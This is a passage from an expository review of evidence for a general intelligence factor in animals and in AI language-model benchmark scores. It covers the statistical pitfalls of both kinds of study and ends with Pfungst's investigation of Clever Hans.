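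The choice of tasks matters at least as much, as two studies of birds show. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on four tasks. The birds learned which picture of an animal went with which picture of food, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, switched between two colours when the experimenters reversed which one earned food, and, in a reaction-time task, pecked a circle as soon as it lit up. Some of the correlations between tasks were negative, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An analysis of all four tasks produced two components of similar size, neither of which had positive loadings for every task. When the reaction-time task was excluded, the other three tasks all loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44–45% of the variance.

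Flaim and Blaisdell left that task out because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move, and only decision time has a consistent relationship with g in people. They conclude that the evidence favours a factor similar to g. But the remaining analysis had only four measures, two of them from the same memory task, and the picture-matching task hardly loaded on the first component. With so few measures, removing one task can determine whether a general factor appears.

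van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, examined this problem directly. They raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions, and 31 of them completed nine tasks. An analysis of all nine found no significant factor. There are 84 ways to choose six tasks out of nine, so the team ran the analysis on every one, and 14 of the 84 produced a significant factor, which explained 28–35% of the variance. A group that happened to choose one of those 14 batteries could have reported g in pheasants, with a percentage like the one for mice.

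Dog studies have had several of these weaknesses at once. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier researchers rotated their factors, did not check whether the narrow factors correlated with one another, and did not report how reliable their tasks were. Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams's study of 68 border collies was an exception. They found a general factor that explained 17% of the variance, but they used only three kinds of task, one of which was unreliable. Bognár and colleagues tested 129 dogs, some mixed-breed and the rest from 33 breeds, on seven cognitive tasks, including following a pointing gesture, getting treats out of a toy and offering new behaviours to earn a reward. They retested 99 of the dogs, up to four times each, to measure how consistent the scores were. They describe the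 resulting structure as hierarchical, meaning that narrower abilities are grouped under broader ones.

### Weak correlations and small samples

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided the problem of percentages by using the correlations themselves. Across 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures, they found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Animals that do well on one test tend to do slightly better on others, but the average correlation is about half of what typical human results imply.

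Unreliable tests may account for part of the difference. If an animal's score changes a lot from one day to the next, it cannot correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists describe the effect with a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is how strongly a test would correlate with a repetition of itself. If two tests both have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between them is half the true one, so an average observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true average of 0.37, close to the human figure. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because researchers have not measured the reliability of most animal tests, but there are signs that it is often low. The pheasants were inconsistent even between two versions of the same colour-learning task, one in green and blue and the other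 in yellow and pink. Banerjee and colleagues found that some of their tamarin tasks had rather low reliability. In song sparrows, which did not show a general factor, task performance was also unreliable from year to year.

Low reliability makes a small correlation hard to interpret, and small samples make it hard to detect. If the true correlation between two tests is 0.185, a study of 22 animals has about a 13% chance of finding it statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 99 animals the chance is about 45%, and reaching 80% would take around 230. Factor analysis can do somewhat better because it combines many correlations, but studies of g in birds have typically used between 11 and 20 subjects, and few primate studies could recruit 230. Small samples can also produce a false g by chance.

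By comparison, the broad agreement about human abilities rests on John Carroll's analysis of more than 460 data sets. Burkart and colleagues accept that animal research will not reach that scale, and recommend repeating studies in new animals and combining the data. The data on the 241 mice show that this is feasible when laboratories keep using the same test battery. But a zoo or research centre seldom has enough primates, and the tests vary between teams.

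### Differences between species

The percentages for G are much higher. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, each roughly a genus. The experiments covered nine types of problem, such as reaching around a barrier, choosing the string with food attached, and tracking an object after it moves out of sight. Groups that did well on one type tended to do well on others, and the great apes did best. In a later study, G correlated strongly with brain size.

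The study's 85% figure for G is most likely a rate of correct predictions, although other researchers often cite it as the share of variance that G explained. Burkart and colleagues list it as variance explained in a table, but their text says that G correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. Banerjee and colleagues, who used the same kind of statistical model, compare it with their own 64.5%, the proportion of comparisons between two monkeys that their factor predicted correctly. The 85% is high, but guessing would achieve 50%, so it should not be compared with the 40% of variance that g explains in people.

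Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) used reports of natural behaviour instead of experiments. For 62 primate species, they counted published accounts of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of up to 0.56 between the five measures. Species' scores on this factor correlated with brain size, with laboratory tests of learning, and with the G that Deaner's group had calculated.

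Species that scientists watch more closely will have more published reports of every behaviour, which biases the counts. Reader's team corrected for research effort, but David Shuker and colleagues, in another commentary on the review, argue that the correction was incomplete because it did not allow for the number of animals under observation. An hour spent watching 50 animals gives more chances to see a rare behaviour than an hour spent watching five. They add that leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, have smaller ranges, and use fewer tools than primates with a more varied diet. Specialised adaptations to each of these conditions could make the five counts rise and fall together without any general ability.

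Burkart and colleagues answer that a method which produced only noise would not yield strong correlations with brain size. This does not fully answer the objection, because group size would bias the results systematically and could itself be related to brain size. The agreement with Deaner's results is better evidence, because those came from experiments on captive animals, which the number of wild animals under observation does not affect.

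The high percentages for G do not mean that general ability matters more between species than within them. Averaging over many animals removes much of the random error in individual scores, which raises the correlations. Correlations also tend to be higher in a more varied sample, and one that runs from lemurs to apes varies far more than a colony of tamarins.

Amici and colleagues studied individuals and species together, using data on 99 primates of seven species: the four great apes, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four domains. In inhibition tasks, an animal might have to reach around a transparent panel instead of straight for the food. In memory tasks, it had to find food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes. In transposition tasks, it had to follow the cup containing the food as the experimenter moved the cups around.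 In support tasks, it had to pull the piece of cloth or string that would bring the food with it.

In their model, differences between species that held across all four domains accounted for 17% of the variance in performance, and differences specific to one domain accounted for another 17%. The remaining 66% was error. Orangutans stood out in inhibition and spider monkeys in support, and the great apes as a group did not outperform the monkeys. Burkart and colleagues list the study as finding neither g nor G. Amici and colleagues interpret the 17% that held across domains as G, but caution that it might come from a few skills, such as working memory, that all the tasks require. They conclude that a general factor exists but cannot explain the results alone.

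The study is weaker evidence about g. When another version of the model included consistent differences between individuals, they explained less than 4% of the variance. But most tasks gave each animal between one and six trials, too few to establish that one chimpanzee is better than another. Different experimenters also tested different species, which could have affected the species results. When Amici and colleagues reanalysed only the three monkey species, all tested by one person, the domain-specific differences still accounted for 13% of the variance.

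Burkart and colleagues suggest that Deaner's group found so much more evidence of G than Amici's because the seven species in Amici's study were so similar in general ability that their specialities masked it. Amici and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2012, but thought that similar species could just as well make a general factor easier to find. They pointed instead to Deaner's collection of tasks, which had almost no tests of inhibition but did include tool use, at which great apes are known to excel. It also had no data for many combinations of species and task. Both explanations could be right, and only a study that gave the same tasks to a wide range of species could separate them.

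Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues proposed another solution in their commentary. If a task is so easy for one species that nearly every member succeeds, it cannot reveal g in that species. They compared children with chimpanzees and removed the tasks on which the children's scores varied least. The more tasks they removed, the more the gap between the species was concentrated on tasks with high g loadings. The relationship between the gap and g loading came close to perfect only when three tasks were left, and three points can easily fall near a line by chance, though Burkart and colleagues consider the puzzle solved.

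### What could produce g and G

Several commentators accepted that the factors exist but denied that they are evidence of general intelligence. One was Arden, who had found the factor in border collies. She and Brendan Zietsch expect to find g in most animal species, whether or not the species has a general ability, because random changes to a complex system usually make it work less well. A mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm all of them, so animals with more harmful mutations will do slightly worse on every test. Arden and Zietsch cite a finding that people whose two copies of the genome share more identical stretches, which expose the effects of harmful variants, score lower on cognitive tests.

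Arden and Zietsch add that mutations of this kind could not explain G, but that differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres might. In that case g and G would have different causes, and finding both would not make either more convincing.

Shuker and colleagues argue that Burkart and colleagues mistake a pattern in the scores for a feature of the mind, although many kinds of mind can produce the same pattern. For example, primates with good depth perception and skilful hands may do better on many tasks that researchers assign to different cognitive domains. Shuker and colleagues also object that nobody has defined general intelligence independently of the correlations it is supposed to explain.

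In their reply, Burkart and colleagues agree that a first factor is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and they think g is unlikely to be a single biological or psychological trait. However, they maintain that natural selection could have acted on g even if it emerges from many interacting processes, and that this claim does not depend on how the correlations arise. This is a reasonable defence of an evolutionary hypothesis, but it does not help determine whether an animal has one ability that it will apply to a new problem, which depends heavily on how the correlations arise.

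They also propose a test of the mutation hypothesis. If g reflects only general health, all abilities should correlate, including those that depend on evolved modules, but if it reflects general intelligence, those abilities should correlate more weakly than the rest.

Other critics object to the choice of tests. Robert Sternberg argued in his commentary that researchers judge animals by human ideas of intelligence, when they should ask how well each species copes with the problems of its own life. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that there is not "one cognition". They argue that skills such as using tools, following a pointing gesture and cooperating evolved separately under different pressures, and that an animal can be outstanding at one and poor at another. In their view, people expect these skills to go together mainly because they do in humans.

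Burkart and colleagues had already answered Sternberg with the example of birds that store food, such as the scrub jays described earlier. They argued that to find out whether such a bird's memory is flexible or specialised, researchers have to give it a problem that its ancestors did not face. This is reasonable, but a poor score on an unfamiliar problem may also mean that the problem did not suit the bird, so researchers need to test animals on both problems their ancestors faced and problems they did not. The low average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found is roughly what one would expect if Bräuer's group were largely right and some weak common influence also existed.

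### Checks outside the battery

Burkart and colleagues want researchers to show that a factor predicts something other than the scores used to calculate it before calling it general intelligence. Mouse researchers have gone furthest in doing this. Mice with higher g scores do better on tests of working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and better still on tests of selective attention, which require responding to one kind of cue and ignoring a conflicting one. They also do better on two tests of reasoning, one that requires finding an efficient way to search a complex maze and another that requires working out what a new item means by eliminating the familiar ones.

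These results show that the factor extends beyond simple learning tasks, but adding tests of memory and reasoning to the battery does not show what causes the factor. Overlapping processes or harmful mutations would produce the same correlations. In their commentary, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that speed of learning could also explain them, because most animal tests require learning by trial and error, and an animal that forms associations quickly will do well on all of those tests. They recommend first training every animal to the same standard and then giving it a single trial with new materials, so that the score depends less on how fast the animal learns.

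An experiment that changes one ability and measures the others is more informative than a correlation. In 2010, Matzel's group trained mice extensively in working memory, and their general learning scores rose. The effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention, which suggests that attention was responsible for much of it. This is some of the best evidence that the mouse tasks share a cause, although the study had only 29 mice. Arslan and colleagues caution that similar claims about training in people are still disputed.

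Researchers have validated G more often than g in primates. Burkart and colleagues found that, across 11 kinds of primate, Deaner's G was strongly related to scores from a separate study of self-control, but they knew of no comparable test of g within a primate species. Bognár and colleagues included such a test in their study of dogs, giving 59 of them a separate test of learning and reversal an average of 13 days after the main battery.

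A more demanding test would be whether g predicts success in ordinary life. In people, it predicts results at school and work, but the evidence from animals is thin and inconsistent. g was related to mating success in one study of 21 male bowerbirds, but not in another study of 11. Burkart and colleagues warn that even a real general ability might not improve reproduction, since a larger brain uses energy that could otherwise go to growth or raising young.

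Burkart and colleagues propose training animals to solve a problem in one domain and then testing whether they can apply the solution in another. If g is a general ability, the animals with the highest g scores should do this best. This check is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "general", but researchers had neglected it most. As of 2017, nobody had tried it with rodents or primates.

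## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers looking for a general factor in AI treat each model as a subject and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this with an unusually large sample. In March 2024 they took scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They sorted the benchmark questions into 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

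Every pair of the 12 AI tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Measurement error explains some of the difference. People get tired and distracted and cannot sit very long tests, whereas half of the AI tests had more than 500 questions and the typical reliability was 0.97. If human tests have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.6, which is still lower than the models' 0.73.

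The structure below the general factor was less clear. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors, but that model gave impossible results (negative variances), and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate for reasons other than these factors. They chose this model after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on a new sample.

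They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that a model acquired in training. Gignac had already argued that a test of intelligence requires novel tasks, which are hard to find for language models. The tests they used also included no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who pointed out that IBM had designed its computer Watson for *Jeopardy!*, the quiz show on which it beat two champions in 2011. He proposed testing such machines on a new set of questions written by experts on human intelligence.

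### Did the factor weaken?

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as developers change how they build models. His data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then compared models from different periods on four of those benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; GSM8K and MATH, which contain school and competition mathematics; and HumanEval, which tests programming.

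| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and fall. He argues that all abilities improved together at first because every laboratory was using larger models and more data. Laboratories then began to specialise, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, caused scores on different benchmarks to diverge.

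The 64% in the last period is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models, 5% of the shuffled data sets gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance has more effect with only four. A correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks across four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. The factor could have weakened, vanished or stayed as strong as before. Krakauer says in an appendix that he could not test this period. He found no significant second factor in any of the data he could test.

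The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight earlier models and seven later ones. It is also what one would expect if the later models were more alike. Suppose general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in every benchmark, so that benchmarks correlate at 0.90. If the next group of models has half the spread in general ability and the same spread in everything else, the correlation falls to 0.69, even though no model has specialised. Krakauer argues that the drop cannot come from progress over time, because models released within six months of each other show almost no time trend. But only the later period lasted six months, while the earlier one lasted 13, which gave its models more time to diverge.

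Saturation reduces the spread further. Once the leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores can differ only slightly, and the remaining differences are more likely to be noise. Woodley of Menie raised the same problem about tasks that nearly every member of a species can solve.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, which he takes as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others. This makes the average correlation between remainders about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The few correlations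 that stayed positive are more informative, including those between MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and between GSM8K and HumanEval.

More recent data still show a strong general factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, well after reasoning models had become common. Across 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

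### How many factors?

Other researchers have also found strong correlations, but they disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic" and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, also needed several factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concluded that Hugging Face's leaderboard seems to rank models on one characteristic.

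The research organisation Epoch AI assumes one main dimension in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks into a single number. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch analysed the underlying data and found that the first component explained about half the variance and a second was on the border of statistical significance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
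|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor (66%) and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component (90%) |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | One component (79%) |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Up to 39 | One component (about 50%), possibly a second |

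The percentages are not strictly comparable, since some describe factors and others principal components. The number of factors found also depends on the rule for keeping them, and Zhu notes that Maimon's group used a more generous rule than parallel analysis, which compares the results with random data. The studies with the most tests also tended to find more factors or a weaker first one, as expected if short batteries missed some of the differences between models.

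The scale of the scores can change how dominant the first factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 language and reasoning tasks. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then rescaled the scores so that a gain near 0% or 100% counted for more than the same gain in the middle, and two factors appeared, accounting for 41% and 37%. He suspects that the original dominant factor reflected model size, and his preferred analysis includes size. But the split appeared whether or not he included it, so the rescaling seems to be responsible. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling made the first factor more dominant, so the effect can go in either direction.

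### Models from different years

If a researcher tests monkeys of every age from infancy to adulthood and analyses them as one group, all the tests will correlate because older monkeys will do better on nearly everything. This will happen even if the adults show no general factor among themselves. The usual remedy is to test animals of the same age or to remove the effect of age statistically.

Release dates have a similar effect on AI models. Krakauer found that a steady trend over time accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, those trends would make them correlate at about 0.58. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns of the same problem. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

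When researchers adjusted AI benchmark scores for time trends or model size, the general factor weakened but remained. Krakauer removed the time trend, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, while all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change included anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns adjusted for model size, which tends to increase over time, and the average correlation between his tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

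These adjustments can remove too much. If developers had spent years improving one general ability, a model's release date would closely track that ability, and adjusting for the date would remove most of the variation in it. The adjustments can also remove too little, because progress has not been perfectly steady. Comparing models from the same few months avoids both problems, but Krakauer's groups of seven and eight models are too small. Several dozen unrelated models released within a few months of each other would be a much better sample, if the benchmarks were hard enough to separate them.

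### Models with common ancestors

Unrelated models are hard to find because developers often train an existing model further (fine-tuning) or merge several models into one. Suppose ten models are fine-tuned from base model A and ten from base model B, which was better than A at both mathematics and programming. If fine-tuning changes each score slightly at random, mathematics and programming scores will correlate almost perfectly across the 20 models, but the only evidence for the correlation is that B was better than A. In effect there are two subjects, and any two subjects that differ on both tests give a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

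Biologists have the same difficulty with species, since two closely related monkeys may resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), an article about applying biologists' methods to languages, describes the solution that Joseph Felsenstein published in 1985. His method of independent contrasts compares differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. A researcher applying it to the 20 models would check whether, of two descendants of A, the one better at math is also better at programming, and then do the same within B's family. The difference between A and B would count only once. Of the 19 comparisons, 18 would show no relationship.

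Ilić and Gignac dealt with relatedness mainly by comparing the models' names. In their strictest sample, they kept only one of any two models that had the same size and names within 20 single-character edits of each other. The results were similar in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. That is reassuring if the strict sample contained fewer related models, but two descendants of the same base model can have completely different names.

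In *AI Cartography*, Michael Hardy and colleagues call the problem "pseudo-replication". They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and controlled for the person or group that had submitted each model, known as the contributor. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as the models' architecture. A strong general factor remained, and it was closely related to model size. However, one contributor may use several base models, and hundreds of contributors may use the same one.

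Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) came closer to the biologists' remedy in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They controlled for each model's base model and looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the benchmark scores.

A full correction would need a family tree of the models, and Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) show how to build one in *PhyloLM*. They gave each model 128 fragments of text to continue, 32 times each, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. The method treats each fragment as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene, so a standard formula from genetics can turn the overlap between two models' continuations into a distance. For models whose history was public, the resulting trees largely matched the known relationships. They did this for 111 open and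 45 closed models, then used the distances to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be very similar within a family, they tested each prediction on a family they left out entirely.

None of these studies combines such a tree with a factor analysis, although the data exist. Combining them would still leave the correction incomplete, because a merged model has more than one parent, and models without a common ancestor may have learned from the same web pages.

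### Training for the benchmarks

Unlike chimpanzees, AI models have engineers trying to raise their scores. AI developers know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and they can collect training data for each. Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce a general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one individually, but they improve all of them because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The contingent world resembles the example of the 50 imaginary companies, in which the richer companies improved all of their machines' routines.

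Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models that scored high on this component were relatively good at computer tasks with many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

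Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and its method of filling in missing scores may have made model families look more distinctive than they are. It replaced each missing score with the average from the five most similar models, which will often belong to the same family.

Hardy and colleagues found clearer signs that training can raise one ability without raising others. After they accounted for the general factor, a model's remaining skill at following precise instructions depended almost entirely on how its developers had tuned it, not on its size. Some of the tuning that improved this skill was associated with lower scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. These are correlations, so the tuning may not have caused the difference, but they would be hard to explain if developers could only raise or lower a single ability.

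Leaked test questions affect the general factor less than one might expect. If they raise every model's score equally, the correlations stay the same, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) indicates that they seldom change models' rankings. The effect of deliberate, legitimate training on a benchmark's type of task is harder to rule out, because rewording the questions does not remove it.

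The remedy from animal research is to use a problem that the subject's history could not have prepared it for, as Burkart and colleagues recommended for birds that store food. Epoch AI similarly proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. It explains that this is hard because outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data, and because benchmarks on which leading models do badly get more attention than those on which they do well. The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are a reasonable candidate, but the evidence would have to come from many models not yet trained for that kind of test.

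### Benchmarks that resemble one another

Amici and colleagues objected to mouse batteries made up mostly of spatial tasks, and their objection also applies to AI benchmarks. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU. Their three tests of knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three was practically the same as counting one test three times.

Benchmark names can make a battery look more varied than it is. Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, and some of their more flexible statistical models still fitted well. This suggests that a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to what its questions have in common.

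But the objection explains only part of the correlations. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding fairly well.

The obvious remedy is a more varied battery, and several groups have started to build one. Epoch AI's data include games, computer-aided design and video as well as exams. The first component of these data explained only about half the variance, which implies an average correlation of at most about 0.5, although missing scores make this figure uncertain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its own strong factor as a sign that many existing benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic cognitive abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post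 on the forum LessWrong, points to tasks that are trivial for people and hard for AI. Such tasks have no consistent place on a single difficulty scale for people and AI.

A new kind of test may not measure a new ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creativity in six domains and found a "creativity factor" that explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for a reasoning test based on letter puzzles, so they concluded that creativity was more than reasoning. But one reasoning test captures only part of what makes some models better than others, so the creativity factor may still be largely the same general factor that appears in mathematics and coding. To separate the two, the researchers would need to analyze creativity tests together with a wide range of other benchmarks.

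### Prediction and transfer

A general factor is useful for predicting scores even if nobody knows what causes it. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, leaving out one benchmark at a time. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in the one left out, while release timing and scale alone predicted 46%. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%, so the benchmarks contain some information that the average doesn't capture.

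Other researchers use this redundancy to save money on testing. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) found that six popular benchmarks contained largely overlapping information about more than 5,000 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report that a model's scores on five benchmarks are enough to predict its other published scores to within about four percentage points.

Predictions of this kind work best for models like those already tested. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compares 11 methods of estimating a full benchmark score from a small selection of questions. All of them depended on similarity between models and became much less accurate for models stronger than those that supplied the data. This is a serious limitation because people usually most want predictions about the newest and strongest model. The general factor is also a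 poor guide to small differences at the top. After Hardy and colleagues allowed for noise, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were still there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place.

Animal researchers want a general factor to predict something outside the test battery, but AI researchers have done little to test this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a combined capability score to predict time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. The combined score predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, but a time horizon is itself a test result. Zhu also leaves open whether benchmark scores predict performance in ordinary professional work, which would be closer to the school and job outcomes that psychologists use to validate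 g.

These predictions show that models which do well on one known benchmark tend to do well on another, but developers may have prepared them for both. They don't show that a model can transfer what it knows to a new kind of task. Burkart and colleagues' proposal for animals, to teach a solution in one domain and test it in another, would test this more directly. With AI, a developer could take two copies of the same model, give only one extra practice in mathematics, and compare them on programming, law and unfamiliar puzzles. The trained copy should do better on all of these if there is one underlying ability and the practice improved it, but only on mathematics and closely related tasks if the abilities are separate. The copies would have the same ancestor, age and earlier training, so the comparison would avoid most of the problems that affect leaderboard data.

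## Cues from the tester and the test

In factor analysis, a chimpanzee that chooses the right cup or a language model that picks the right option gets credit even if the tester or the test gave the answer away. Comparative psychologists call it cue-reading when a subject gets information about the right answer from something other than the question. They also call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, read German and name musical notes.

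Hans's successes on many different tasks had a common cause, his skill at watching people. Similarly, if all the tests in a battery leaked their answers in the same way, the subjects best at picking up the leak would get the highest scores on every test, and a general factor would appear.

### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin who spent four years educating him. According to Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911, first published in German in 1907), von Osten used a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots, and Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made it hard to believe that his owner was secretly signalling to him.

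In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men examined von Osten's horse, Hans, over two days. They included a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, the director of the Berlin zoo, and Carl Stumpf, the head of the university's Psychological Institute. Some watched von Osten's head, and others watched his eyes or one of his hands. They saw no signals and declared unanimously that he was not using tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people concluded that Hans could think, although the commission had not said so and had recommended further research. The commission was right to clear von Osten of fraud, but its members could rule out only the signals they knew how to recognise.

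Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, first compared Hans's answers when the questioner knew the correct answer with his answers when the questioner did not. This test did not depend on recognising the signal. To test whether Hans could read numerals, for example, Pfungst showed him cards that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

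| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Von Osten asked some of these questions himself. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10 when von Osten could not see the card, but tapped both numbers correctly when von Osten could see it.

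Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer was not always enough to rule out cues. In 14 tests with calendar dates, Hans gave the right day of the week four times. His keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the day for each of those four dates. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, neither the keeper nor Hans could name the day.

To find out how the answers reached Hans, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 tests, Hans struggled so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst could not be sure whether he had, and classed them as "undecided". Separating these cases mattered even more with the smaller blinders that von Osten had preferred. With those, Hans got 24% right when he certainly could not see the questioner and 72% right in the undecided cases. If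 Pfungst had counted the undecided cases as unseen, Hans would have appeared to score 53% without seeing anyone. Other observers had been less careful. A general, for example, wrote in a newspaper that Hans answered correctly with his right eye covered.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to look at the horse's hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. Lowering his head a little started the tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he stayed bent forward past the right number, Hans kept tapping until he straightened up, giving 20 when asked for 13 and 14 when asked for the sum of 3 and 4. If the signal came slightly late, Hans's foot wavered in mid-air or he tapped once too often. Spectators had taken this for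 uncertainty about the sum.

The deliberate movements were needed to prove that movement alone could produce Hans's answers, without any arithmetic. The earlier tests had shown only that the answers came from people, since the questioner had to know them, and that Hans needed to see the questioner, since blinders interfered with his answers.

Pfungst also took the horse's place in the laboratory. He asked 25 people to think of a number, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he thought he saw them signal. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and very few noticed it. Pfungst himself had signalled to Hans for some time before he realised it, so even an honest tester can give cues unknowingly.

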